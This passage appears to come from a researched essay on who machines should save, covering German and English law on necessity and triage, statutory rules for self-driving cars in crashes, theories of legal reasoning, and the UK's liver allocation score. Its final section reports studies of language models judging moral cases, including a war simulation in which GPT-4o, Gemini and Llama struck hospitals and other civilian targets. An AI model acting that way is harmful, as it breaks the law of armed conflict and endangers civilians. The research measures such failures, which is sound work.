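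Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The section made current and short-term probability of survival the only criterion, barred the use of age, disability and frailty as criteria, and normally required two experienced doctors to agree. It also prohibited taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another. Under this rule, New York's withdrawals after scheduled assessments would have been illegal whenever their purpose was to give the ventilator to another patient.

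Fourteen doctors, supported by their union, challenged the section, and the court declared it void in an order of 23 September 2025. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, that only a valid statute could justify the interference, and that the federation had no power to pass this one. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, the court reasoned that the section dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to fight it. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not examine whether the criteria themselves were constitutional, and it rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions.

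The ruling did not give doctors a right to choose patients as they see fit. The duty to protect disabled people that the court announced in 2021 still stands. The states can now legislate, and Berlin's government has told the city-state's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that it will work with the others towards a uniform rule. Until they act, a hospital that wants to program triage software has a constitutional principle to follow but no statutory rule. The law firm Heuking (2025), in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act*, warns that this affects doctors' risk of criminal charges.

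### Justified or excused

Criminal lawyers distinguish several reasons why a person may not be punished. Lawful conduct breaks no rule. Justified conduct would normally break a rule but is permitted in the circumstances, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. Excused conduct is still wrong, but the law does not punish the person because it would be unfair to expect them to act better.

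The German Criminal Code covers justification and excuse in neighbouring sections. Under section 34, an act that averts a danger is justified if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. German lawyers generally hold that one life never outweighs another, and that numbers make no difference, so section 34 does not justify killing one innocent person to save five. Section 35 excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a danger to their own life, limb or liberty, or to that of a relative or someone close to them. German lawyers also discuss an unwritten excuse for a person in an extreme conflict of conscience who sacrifices some people to save more, but they dispute its limits.

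The airliner judgment depends on this distinction. The court held that parliament could not make it lawful to shoot down innocent passengers, but it did not decide how criminal law should treat a minister who ordered it anyway. Such a minister might be excused, even though nobody could have authorised the act beforehand.

English law is less tidy than German law, and harsher. Coleridge rejected necessity as a justification and would not accept temptation as an excuse, so only the Crown's mercy could spare the defendants, whom German law might have excused. In *Howe* (1987), the House of Lords confirmed that duress, meaning a threat that overcomes a person's will, is no defence to murder. *Necessity as a Justification in Re A (Children)* notes that Brooke seemed ready to treat necessity as an excuse, but argues that his judgment makes sense only as a justification. This seems right, because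 the surgeons were not panicking and asked for permission before they operated. A court can give that permission in advance, but excusing a wrong before it happens makes little sense.

An excuse based on human fear does not apply to a machine. A car's software does not freeze or panic, and no prosecutor will charge it. Its programmer works at a desk, months before any crash, and can consult colleagues. A programmer might still appeal to the unwritten German excuse, because any rule for unavoidable crashes will endanger somebody, and the conflict of conscience could be real. But that excuse was meant for one desperate act, and the programmer's choice will run in thousands of cars. Nor would it help a regulator, who cannot approve a braking system on the ground that what it does is wrong but its maker should be excused.

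Software that doesn't feel pressure can be held to the law's rules, even though the law would excuse a terrified driver for a manoeuvre it forbids the car to make. Coleridge's judgment suggests why this isn't unfair to machines. He wrote that "we are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves", and the law excuses people because they fall short of those standards under pressure. This reasoning applies only where there is a rule to follow, however, and German and British lawmakers have written surprisingly few rules for crashes.

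### Rules written before the crash

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published twenty rules for automated and connected driving. In Rule 8, the commission held that true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend on the actual situation and on unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It added that a human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and that engineers cannot readily turn such a judgment, made afterwards with all the circumstances in view, into a general rule made beforehand.

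Rule 9 comes closer to an instruction. In an unavoidable accident, it strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. (The Moral Machine, an online survey about crashes, asked participants to choose between characters who differed in several of these features.) It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable", and people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not.

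Parliament put only part of this into law. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, lists what the technical equipment of an autonomous vehicle must be able to do. Under number 2, the vehicle must comply by itself with the traffic rules addressed to drivers and must have an accident-avoidance system. In English translation, the three requirements for that system are that it

- (a) "is designed to avoid and reduce harm",
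- (b) in the event of unavoidable alternative harm to different legal interests, "takes into account the importance of the legal interests", with the protection of human life having "the highest priority", and
- (c) in the event of an unavoidable alternative danger to human lives, "provides for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

A car must therefore hit a parked van rather than a child, and must not favour a young cyclist over an old one. The section has no rule about the number of people at risk, and it omits the commission's sentence about uninvolved people.

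British legislators set an overall level of safety but gave no rule for dilemmas. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised vehicles to reach a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the vehicle who could take over, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but keeps other duties, such as insuring it. If there is no such person, a licensed operator has duties of its own. It can be a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give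 it false information.

The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but much of it needs further regulations to take effect. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026. Until ministers settle the statement of safety principles, manufacturers know the level of safety they must reach but not how ministers want risk divided among road users.

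### Two people ahead, one to the side

A self-driving car rounds a bend at a lawful speed, and two people are on the road ahead. It brakes but cannot stop in time. If it goes straight, each of them has a 50% risk of death. If it swerves, they are safe, but a bystander on the pavement has a 50% risk. The expected number of deaths is 1 if the car goes straight and 0.5 if it swerves. If the two risks are independent, going straight also gives a 75% chance that at least one person dies, against 50% for swerving. No individual faces more than a 50% risk either way, so a contractualist finds no stronger complaint on either side unless there is a reason to treat the bystander's position as special.

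Rule 8 would put this among the cases that engineers cannot program in a way that is beyond question, but the car still has to do something. Rule 9's sentence on reducing injuries favours swerving, while its sentence on uninvolved people favours going straight. The bystander looks uninvolved. It is less clear whether the two people on the road helped to create the risk, particularly if they are pedestrians crossing where they were entitled to. It is also unclear whether exposing someone to a 50% risk counts as sacrificing them. The commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but thought it might be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people when everyone affected is already in danger. It acknowledged that its members did not fully agree on this.

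Under section 1e(2), the duty to reduce harm favours swerving if "harm" means expected harm, while the duty to follow traffic rules favours staying off the pavement. The ban on using personal characteristics does not help decide between them, because both options endanger people and the case does not specify their age or health. Being a bystander is not a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense, since it describes where someone is standing. The statute has no rule on whether two lives count for more than one.

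Under the 2006 constitutional ruling, parliament cannot authorise the air force to kill innocent passengers to save others. Perhaps it also cannot authorise a car to drive at an innocent bystander for the same purpose. But a manufacturer is not the state, and the judges were considering near-certain death rather than a 50% chance of it. The ruling therefore makes it legally risky to program a car to swerve, but does not settle whether doing so is forbidden.

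English criminal law would treat a human driver here with some flexibility. Murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. If that was not the driver's purpose, a jury may still find intention where death or serious injury was virtually certain and the driver knew it. A 50% risk of death is well below virtual certainty, although serious injury might be much more likely. Causing death by dangerous driving requires driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and someone who swerved to spare two people may not have driven that badly. English courts have also allowed the defence of duress of circumstances for some driving offences, where people acted reasonably to avoid death or serious injury. The driver who braked and went straight would probably have committed no offence, because the danger was not their fault.

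Most of this does not apply when software drives the car. The user-in-charge is immune, and the self-driving entity is not a driver. Prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter against an engineer, or corporate manslaughter against the company, but both offences require a seriously deficient standard of care. It would be hard to convict a company that chose the lower expected number of deaths, recorded its reasons and tested the system, or one that programmed its cars to brake and stay in lane. English criminal law therefore probably punishes neither design and does not determine which is right.

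In negligence law, the bystander's family would have to show that whoever designed the car failed to take reasonable care. Judges consider how likely and how serious an injury was, and what it would have cost to avoid it. For a human driver they also make allowance for the "agony of the moment", since people in a sudden emergency cannot weigh everything up. A designer had time, so that allowance disappears, but the standard that replaces it is undeveloped. Is it reasonable to halve the expected deaths by moving the danger to somebody who was safe? The ordinary balancing test compares a risk with the burden of preventing it, and gives no clear guidance when the burden is a risk to someone else's life. (Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer can owe the victim compensation without proof that anybody was careless, so families may get paid without a court ever answering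 the question.)

### Victims nobody has met yet

Some lawyers and philosophers think the programmer's choice is easier to justify than the driver's. A driver who swerves aims the car at a particular person, whereas a programmer chooses a policy for people nobody can yet identify, much as an engineer designing a junction accepts that different layouts will injure different people. If each of us is equally likely to be any of the three people in the example, our chance of death is one in three if the car goes straight and one in six if it swerves. Everyone, including the bystander who is later killed, would therefore have chosen the rule that swerves.

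This argument is good if everyone is equally likely to be in each position, but people are not. Someone who never travels by car and walks along a busy road every day is far more likely to be the bystander than the person saved by swerving. For someone who is always the bystander, the rule raises the risk in this example from zero to 50%. The rule could still be fair to them if the cars made their walks much safer overall, but that depends on accident figures, not on the victims being unknown.

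The airliner case is a more direct test. The German statute was itself a general rule for unknown future victims. Frequent flyers challenged it, and the court let them sue because the rule might one day be applied to them. The judges rejected the supposed consent of passengers, even though a passenger before take-off might well prefer a policy that saves more people. They looked at the moment of application, when the state would be killing particular people. A car's rule also has a moment of application, when the sensors detect a person on the pavement and the software steers towards them.

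Calling the bystander's death a side effect does not distinguish it from the passengers' deaths. The car would save the two people just as well if the pavement were empty, but the air force, which needed to stop the plane, would also have been glad to find it empty. The court still held that the state would be using the passengers' deaths as a means. The size of the risk offers a better distinction. Every road law exposes somebody to danger, and no court could treat all of that danger as sacrifice. The argument from unknown victims becomes much weaker somewhere between a tiny risk spread across the population and a 50% risk to one visible person, but no German or British statute specifies where.

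The 2021 triage ruling shows that advance rules about who lives can be lawful, and even required, when they decide who receives help. A patient who loses out under such a rule dies of the illness, whereas the bystander would die because the car turned. If that distinction is sound, a hospital may program its software to allocate treatment by patients' chances of short-term survival, but a carmaker that counts lives in the same way needs a further argument for endangering someone who was safe.

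### Does the law always contain an answer?

An engineer who wants to test whether the car follows the law needs to know the correct output. Legal philosophers disagree about whether there is one in the example of the two people and the bystander.

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that legal rules use general words, which clearly apply to some cases and doubtfully to others. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a toy car. In doubtful cases existing law does not settle the answer, and the judge has to make new law within the limits that existing law sets. On Hart's view, section 1e(2) clearly applies when the car must choose between a van and a child, but very likely does not clearly apply when it must choose between two people and one. Until a court or parliament decides, neither swerving nor going straight is the legally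 right answer, though a judge could give better or worse reasons for either.

Ronald Dworkin replied, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and later books, that law contains principles as well as rules. His favourite example was an 1889 New York case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought that even hard cases almost always have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best fit and justify the legal record as a whole. He imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, who could find it.

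Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would read *Dudley and Stephens*, *Re A*, the statutes on driving and, in Germany, the airliner judgment, and ask which principle explains them best. He might conclude that the law forbids moving a deadly danger onto an innocent person unless that person is already its source. Or he might conclude that this principle covers only intended or nearly certain killing, and that a general duty to reduce harm governs risks on the road. Both readings fit most of the materials, so he has to decide which is morally better. Hart's followers take persistent disagreement of this kind as evidence that no legal answer exists yet. Dworkin's followers reply that people can disagree about something that has a correct answer. That is a fair reply, but a tester who marks a car's choice as wrong would still be relying on a moral argument that the car's designer can dispute.

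Joshua Davis, an American law professor, asks in *Artificial Wisdom?* (2019) whether a computer could take part in that argument. He is concerned that saying what the law requires sometimes involves moral judgment, which may depend on the first-person point of view of someone who has to decide what to do. Science describes the world from outside, and Davis suspects that a machine built on such descriptions may become more intelligent than any lawyer without gaining the wisdom to make such judgments.

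How much this limits machines depends on whether Hart or Dworkin is right about law. On Hart's view, software without moral judgment could in principle still find the law wherever rules and precedents settle a matter, and would be inadequate only where judges have to make new law. Dworkin holds that finding the law also requires moral judgment, even in cases that look easy because everyone happens to agree. If he is right, the limit would affect far more of a court's work.

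Davis's premise is open to doubt, because a program that has learned from enough careful people's judgments may reach the same conclusions without a point of view of its own. But that helps least in choices between lives, where there are few judgments to learn from. The English rulings on such choices include a lifeboat case and a case about conjoined twins, but very little about cars. A program trained on them could still predict, perhaps accurately, how a judge would decide the crash. The judge could not simply adopt that prediction, because the parties are asking what the law requires, and a prediction of the ruling is not a reason for making it.

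## By what standard could a machine's choice be called good?

The law gives hospitals and transplant services wide discretion in choosing between patients, so a choice can be lawful but still bad. Calling a machine's choice good requires specifying a moral standard, and New York's and Pittsburgh's are only two of the possible ones.

Suppose one donated liver becomes available and three patients could use it. The table gives each patient's expected years of life, averaged over all possible outcomes. The Ben in the table is not the man who needed the ventilator. Suppose also that the figures are exactly right.

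| | Ada, 30 | Ben, 60 | Cleo, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years in the next five, without a transplant | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected years in the next five, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Gain within five years | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 25 | 12 | 5 |

Ben would gain the most from the liver within five years, Ada would gain the most over a lifetime, and Cleo will die soonest without it. A lottery would give each a one-in-three chance.

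### Lives, years and need

Saving the most lives is an attractive standard because everybody counts once, whatever their age or prospects. It can guide the choice even with a single liver, because more livers will arrive. Ada can probably wait for the next one, while Ben and Cleo probably can't, so giving this liver to one of them may save two people, where giving it to Ada would save one. Ben looks like the safer choice of the two because he has the better outlook after surgery. The standard's weakness is that no patient is saved forever, so somebody must decide how long a patient has to survive to count as saved. Beyond that point, the standard treats Cleo's five extra years as equal to Ada's 25.

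People who would rather count years of life argue that a transplant gives time, and that anybody offered 5 or 25 more years would take the 25. By their standard, Ada should get the transplant. John Harris, a British philosopher, objected that this standard puts unlucky people in "double jeopardy", because an illness or disability that already shortens somebody's life also becomes a reason to refuse them treatment. Poverty shortens lives too, so a service that counts years of life may end up sending organs to the better off. Another reason to favour Ada is that she has had only 30 years and Ben has had 60. This "fair innings" argument would support her even if she stood to gain fewer years than he did.

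A rule of greatest need first would give the liver to Cleo, who can expect to live about ten weeks without it. Its defenders hold that the worst-off person has the strongest claim. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, notes that most national schemes work this way, that people find the rule easy to understand, and that doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant. Need is usually measured with the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD), which transplant services in the Eurotransplant group of European countries have used since 2006. As *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* explains, MELD uses three blood-test results to estimate the risk of dying on the waiting list, and takes no account of survival after a transplant. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that unless such a system sets an upper limit on severity,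 some livers will go to people too ill to survive for long.

Time until death is also a narrow measure of need. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) is a joint statement by seven patient groups about the UK's liver scheme. (PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a disease of the bile ducts.) It quotes a patient who waited more than three years and became too ill to work: "I wasn't living; I was existing." That patient could stay near the bottom of a ranking by risk of death throughout the wait.

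### Lotteries and limits

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek defended giving each person an equal chance of being saved. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each, and said he would toss a coin. He argued that losses do not add up across people, because if the five die, nobody suffers more than one death. Most philosophers find this hard to accept, since by the same reasoning a rescuer would toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million.

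The case for drawing lots is easier to make with one liver, because the number of recipients is the same whoever wins. The argument is that Cleo's whole future is at stake, and nobody can fairly ask her to give up every chance because Ada would gain more. (Most of the language models that chose between kidney patients also chose lots.) But a lottery with equal chances yields an average gain of 14 years of life, against 25 if Ada always gets the liver. A compromise is to weight the lottery. If the chances are proportional to the years each patient would gain, Ada has about 60%, Ben 29% and Cleo 12%, and the average gain rises to about 19 years.

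Some people care less about the ranking than about the facts used to produce it. They would set fixed limits on what a decision-maker may consider, as the German ethics commission did when it prohibited distinctions by age or gender in unavoidable crashes. The best argument for such limits is that some facts about a person are no reason to give them less, even where those facts improve a prediction. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* discusses whether to use such facts in allocating scarce livers. Predicting how patients will behave might increase the benefit from the livers, so someone who only wants to maximise benefit should welcome accurate predictions. But anyone who thinks a hospital has no right to consider a patient's likely future conduct should want them banned, however accurate they are.

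Limits have two drawbacks. A ban on using age does not determine whether Ada, Ben or Cleo gets the liver, so the hospital still needs another standard. Also, software that is not given a patient's age can often estimate it from the rest of the record.

### Procedures and professionals

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, expected reasonable people to keep disagreeing about these questions, so they proposed judging the procedure an institution uses to set limits on care. Under their proposal, an institution should publish its rules and the reasons for them, and people looking for fair terms should be able to accept those reasons as relevant. Patients should be able to challenge a decision, and the institution should revise its rules when new evidence or arguments appear. Somebody should also enforce these conditions.

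A patient who loses under such a procedure at least knows why and can argue back. But two transplant services could both meet the conditions and give the same liver to different people, and a fair procedure can still produce a rule that treats some group badly. (How people who disagree could settle on one rule, perhaps by having a machine learn it from public judgments, is a further problem.)

A more modest standard is that the machine perform no worse than a competent professional, which is roughly what British law requires of self-driving cars. Where this standard applies, the argument for it is strong, because rejecting an imperfect system that does better than the people it would replace leads to avoidable deaths. It works well for driving, where almost everybody agrees on what counts as a bad outcome. But three competent surgeons might choose three different patients for the same liver,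 and comparing a machine with them requires some standard for judging the surgeons. A flaw in a national algorithm also affects patients across the country, whereas one surgeon's blind spot affects those of one hospital.

### How the UK's liver score works

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the UK's active waiting list for a liver, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre chose among their own patients by estimated need. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public authority that runs organ donation, set up a working group to compare alternatives. The authority's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that the group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival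 from the day a patient joined the list.

The working group considered need, benefit and "utility", which favours whoever would live longest after the transplant (Ada). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in a simulation, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. The simulation answered the question in the group's brief, but it did not show whether deaths and years of life were the right things to count.

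The scheme started on 20 March 2018. It covers livers from donors whose brains have died, about half the supply, while centres still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped. For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible adult with chronic liver disease or liver cancer whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's:

1. It estimates how many days of the next five years the patient would live without a transplant.
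2. It estimates how many days they would live with this particular liver.
3. It subtracts the first number from the second, and the patient with the highest result gets the first offer.

In symbols, let S₁(t) be the chance that the patient is alive after t years with the transplant, and S₀(t) the chance without it. The score is then the area between the two survival curves up to year five:

Score = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

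Ben's 3.2 years come to about 1,170 days, against about 660 for Cleo and 620 for Ada. The computer uses six facts about the donor and 16 about the patient, including age, several blood tests and the type of disease. A surgeon can decline the offer, and the liver then usually goes to the next patient on the list.

The scheme also uses standards other than benefit. People whose livers have suddenly failed come first, and among them priority goes to whoever registered earliest, subject to blood-group rules. Another group has "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, which can ruin a life without soon ending it. These patients would rarely score high enough on benefit to be offered a liver, so the computer runs a lottery between groups that gives each liver a 10% chance of going to their list, where waiting time decides who receives it.

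### What five years leaves out

With a five-year horizon, a patient's score cannot exceed five years minus the years they can expect without a transplant. Ada can expect 3.0 years without one, so her score cannot exceed 2.0. Ben's score is 3.2, so he would rank ahead of her even if the operation were certain to give her the full five years.

By the lifetime figures, the transplant gives Ada another 23.3 years after year five and Ben another 8.8, but the score gives those years a weight of zero. If w is the weight of a later year compared with an earlier one, Ada overtakes Ben when 1.7 + 23.3w is greater than 3.2 + 8.8w, or when w exceeds about 0.10. Anyone who thinks a year of life in 2035 is worth at least an eighth of a year now should therefore give this liver to Ada.

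In March 2015, before the scheme began, Walmsley (2015) responded for the patient charity PSC Support in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, accepting transplant benefit in principle but objecting that stopping the count at five years did not reflect what a transplant gives its recipient. The 2025 joint statement attributes the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme was set up.

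Researchers later modelled the score using records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. They had complete records for 1,808 patients ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over were equally ill by the usual British measure, UKELD, with a median of 56 in both groups, but the two groups received very different scores.

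| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days of survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days of survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

In the second row, both groups come close to the five-year limit of 1,826 days after a transplant, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the first row. What the scheme calls benefit therefore differs between these age groups mostly because of predicted need, which age strongly influences. A younger patient with the median 861 days could score at most 965, well below the older group's median, however well the surgery went. Some older patients could expect an offer while their illness was below the minimum severity for joining the list, whereas many younger ones had to become very ill first. PSC Support and the other patient groups quoted this research when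 they asked for a review of how the score weights age.

Part of the gap may be real, since older patients may withstand liver failure less well, but part may be an error. The Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in waiting-list data could distort the predictions. One familiar source of bias is that the sickest patients tend to get a transplant quickly, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one.

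A longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without transplants over a longer period, though still with a cut-off. The gain was 4.9 years for recipients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for older people. These figures are rough because the two groups may have differed in other ways. They suggest that the twofold advantage of older patients depends heavily on the horizon, and that Ada's 25 years should not be assumed for every young patient.

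After 2018, the scheme gave older patients a larger share of livers, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across the age range. If fairness means that everyone on the list has the same risk of dying while waiting, the scheme became fairer across age groups.

### Cancer, hospital beds and the year of registration

About 17% of adults who join the ordinary waiting list have hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. For these patients, the score also uses details such as the size and number of their tumours. Separate statistical models cover patients with and without cancer, so a distortion in either can move a whole group up or down the list.

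The committee monitoring the scheme was concerned early on about the number of livers offered to patients with this cancer, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating Transplant Benefit Score Parameter Estimates* (2020). In their 2025 statement, patient groups describe an adjustment to correct an "unintended consequence" for these patients, and ask whether it worked. They cite a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by several of the researchers who studied age; its title called the algorithm's output "implausible". *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a single model for patients with and without the cancer, which would at least put them on the same scale, but concedes that doctors have not agreed whether benefit should guide allocation at all.

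Updating the score brought out a more obscure choice, the baseline year, which could change who received an offer. The year in which a patient registered is one of the score's 16 facts because survival changes over time, and the statisticians had to pick one year as the baseline. They had used the earliest, but when they refitted the models, they got unexpected results and traced them to this setting. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* (2021) explains that the authority's liver advisory group agreed to use the latest period, 2013 to 2016, instead.

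In May 2023 the authority went further and, for patients without cancer, set the weight given to being in hospital to zero. This factor had been statistically significant, so the authority was willing to override its own model. The published list of characteristics still includes hospital status but gives no weights, so a patient reading it would assume that being in hospital counts.

### What the transplant authority replied and changed

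The authority's statisticians and clinicians defended the scheme by pointing to its results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that in the first two years fewer people died on the waiting list, while survival after transplantation did not worsen. By the measures its designers had chosen, the scheme did better than the doctors' choices and regional boundaries it replaced.

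Later results are harder to interpret. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the scheme up to September 2025. Before the scheme began, 10% to 11% of adults died within a year of joining the list or left it in that time because their condition had worsened. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so neither the best nor the worst year shows the effect of the score alone.

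The authority began using new estimates in October 2022 and then reviewed the whole scheme. It invited patients to complete a survey, for which the British Liver Trust set out the arguments for and against need, utility and benefit. In September 2025 it offered two webinars on its draft recommendations, one open to the public (PSC Support, *NLOS*, 2025).

PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft six days later, describes recommendations that would change the standard itself. The draft proposed a score based on need that included quality of life, and advised against using age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a tool for calculating priority scores and an immediate right to appeal against one's priority. The charity welcomed these recommendations but was angry that changes the authority had agreed more than five years earlier had still not been implemented.

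Daniels and Sabin would find the record mixed. The authority published its aims, monitored the results and eventually asked patients what the aims should be. But patients could not tell how much each fact counted towards their score, and they could not appeal against the score. They could appeal only earlier, when seeking to join the list. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that has considered people who fall outside the standard criteria for joining since 2011.

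The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, with age among its inputs. In November the authority's statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). Manas (2025) announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the Edinburgh research on age, and Mumford heads the authority's statistical studies of transplantation.

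Switching to a needs-based score would not automatically help Ada. If the new score ranks patients by how long they would live without a transplant, she comes last. If it relies on blood tests and leaves age out, she ranks equally with a 60-year-old who has the same results, and if it includes quality of life, she may move ahead. The score's designers have to choose between these versions, all of which they could describe as needs-based.

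### What an accurate prediction proves

Leaving out Ada's sixth year gives it a value of zero in the score, though the people who settled on five years need not have thought it was worthless. They had good statistical reasons to be cautious about later years, because the authority had little long-term data and predictions become less reliable further into the future. A designer who wanted to avoid the moral choice could have used a rough estimate for later years or reported the ranking under several cutoffs, so that doctors and patients could see when a different patient came first.

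Accuracy still matters a great deal. Suppose the model predicted that Ada would live 3.0 years without a transplant, when the true figure is 1.0. Her gain within five years is then 3.7, and by the score's own standard she should come before Ben. Statisticians can find and correct such an error. Younger patients complain both that the model may predict their survival wrongly and that it leaves out the years they would gain after the fifth, and better predictions can answer only the first complaint. If the original figures are right, even a flawless five-year model gives the liver to Ben, and a test of its five-year predictions will not show that Ada has lost 25 years.

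Similar questions arise with heart transplants in the United States. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a new score for medical urgency. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.807 at predicting which candidates would die without a transplant, compared with 0.693 for the current system. Among the candidates it ranked first, 15.7% died within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% under the current system. William Parker, one of the researchers, thinks that switching could save more lives. He may be right, but that also depends on how long the sicker recipients live after the transplant, which an urgency score does not measure. The new score is an improvement if hearts should go to whoever would die soonest, but a different test would be needed to show whether it favors those who would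 gain the most years of life.

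## How well do AI systems judge moral cases?

Language models are harder to test on cases like Anna and Ben's than on arithmetic, because the people who would write the answer key disagree about ethics. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite verdict per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and could at most estimate what its own trainer would say.

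Researchers have mostly measured whether a model obeys a written rule, whether its choices match people's, how highly people rate its answers, and whether it answers the same way when nothing relevant has changed. None of these is the same as judging well. A model could match people's choices perfectly by copying a prejudiced public, or be perfectly consistent by always picking the older patient.

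### Obeying a written rule

The closest thing to a correct answer in a moral case is a rule that people have already adopted. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilian from military targets. In each simulation, the same language model played six invented countries in a 14-turn military crisis. On each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

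All three models broke the rule. Llama attacked at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively. Each simulation allows up to 252 actions, so even Llama's average is below 1.5% of the possible total, but an air force that bombed a hospital once in every hundred decisions would not have a good record. The strikes also became more harmful over time. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target (one that serves both soldiers and civilians, such as a port) an expected number of civilian casualties, taken from three past attacks. The average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

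Drinkall treats the casualty figures as relative because they rest on only three past attacks. The models were commercial versions not adapted for military use. No people played any of the countries, so the results do not show whether officers would have done better. The written rule also covers only part of the problem. The models chose dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per simulation, with no significant difference between models. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on weighing the military gain against the harm to civilians, and the simulation could not score those choices as right or wrong.

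A hospital could run a similar test with New York's colour codes and count how often a model assigns the wrong one. That would show whether the model can apply New York's rule, but not whether the rule should put Anna first.

### Agreement with people

Where there is no written rule, researchers often compare a model's judgments with the public's. The best-known early example was Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's judgments about everyday situations. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021; journal version 2025), Delphi's builders scored it by whether people agreed with its verdicts.

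A model's agreement with people is some evidence that it judges well, but people can share a mistake. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. A model without this bias would agree with people less and so score lower on a test that measures agreement.

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 the crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to hold them more rigidly. Later models were similarly rigid when choosing who should receive a kidney. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on choices that earlier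 researchers had put to people. In the first experiment, the models went through a set of 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants.

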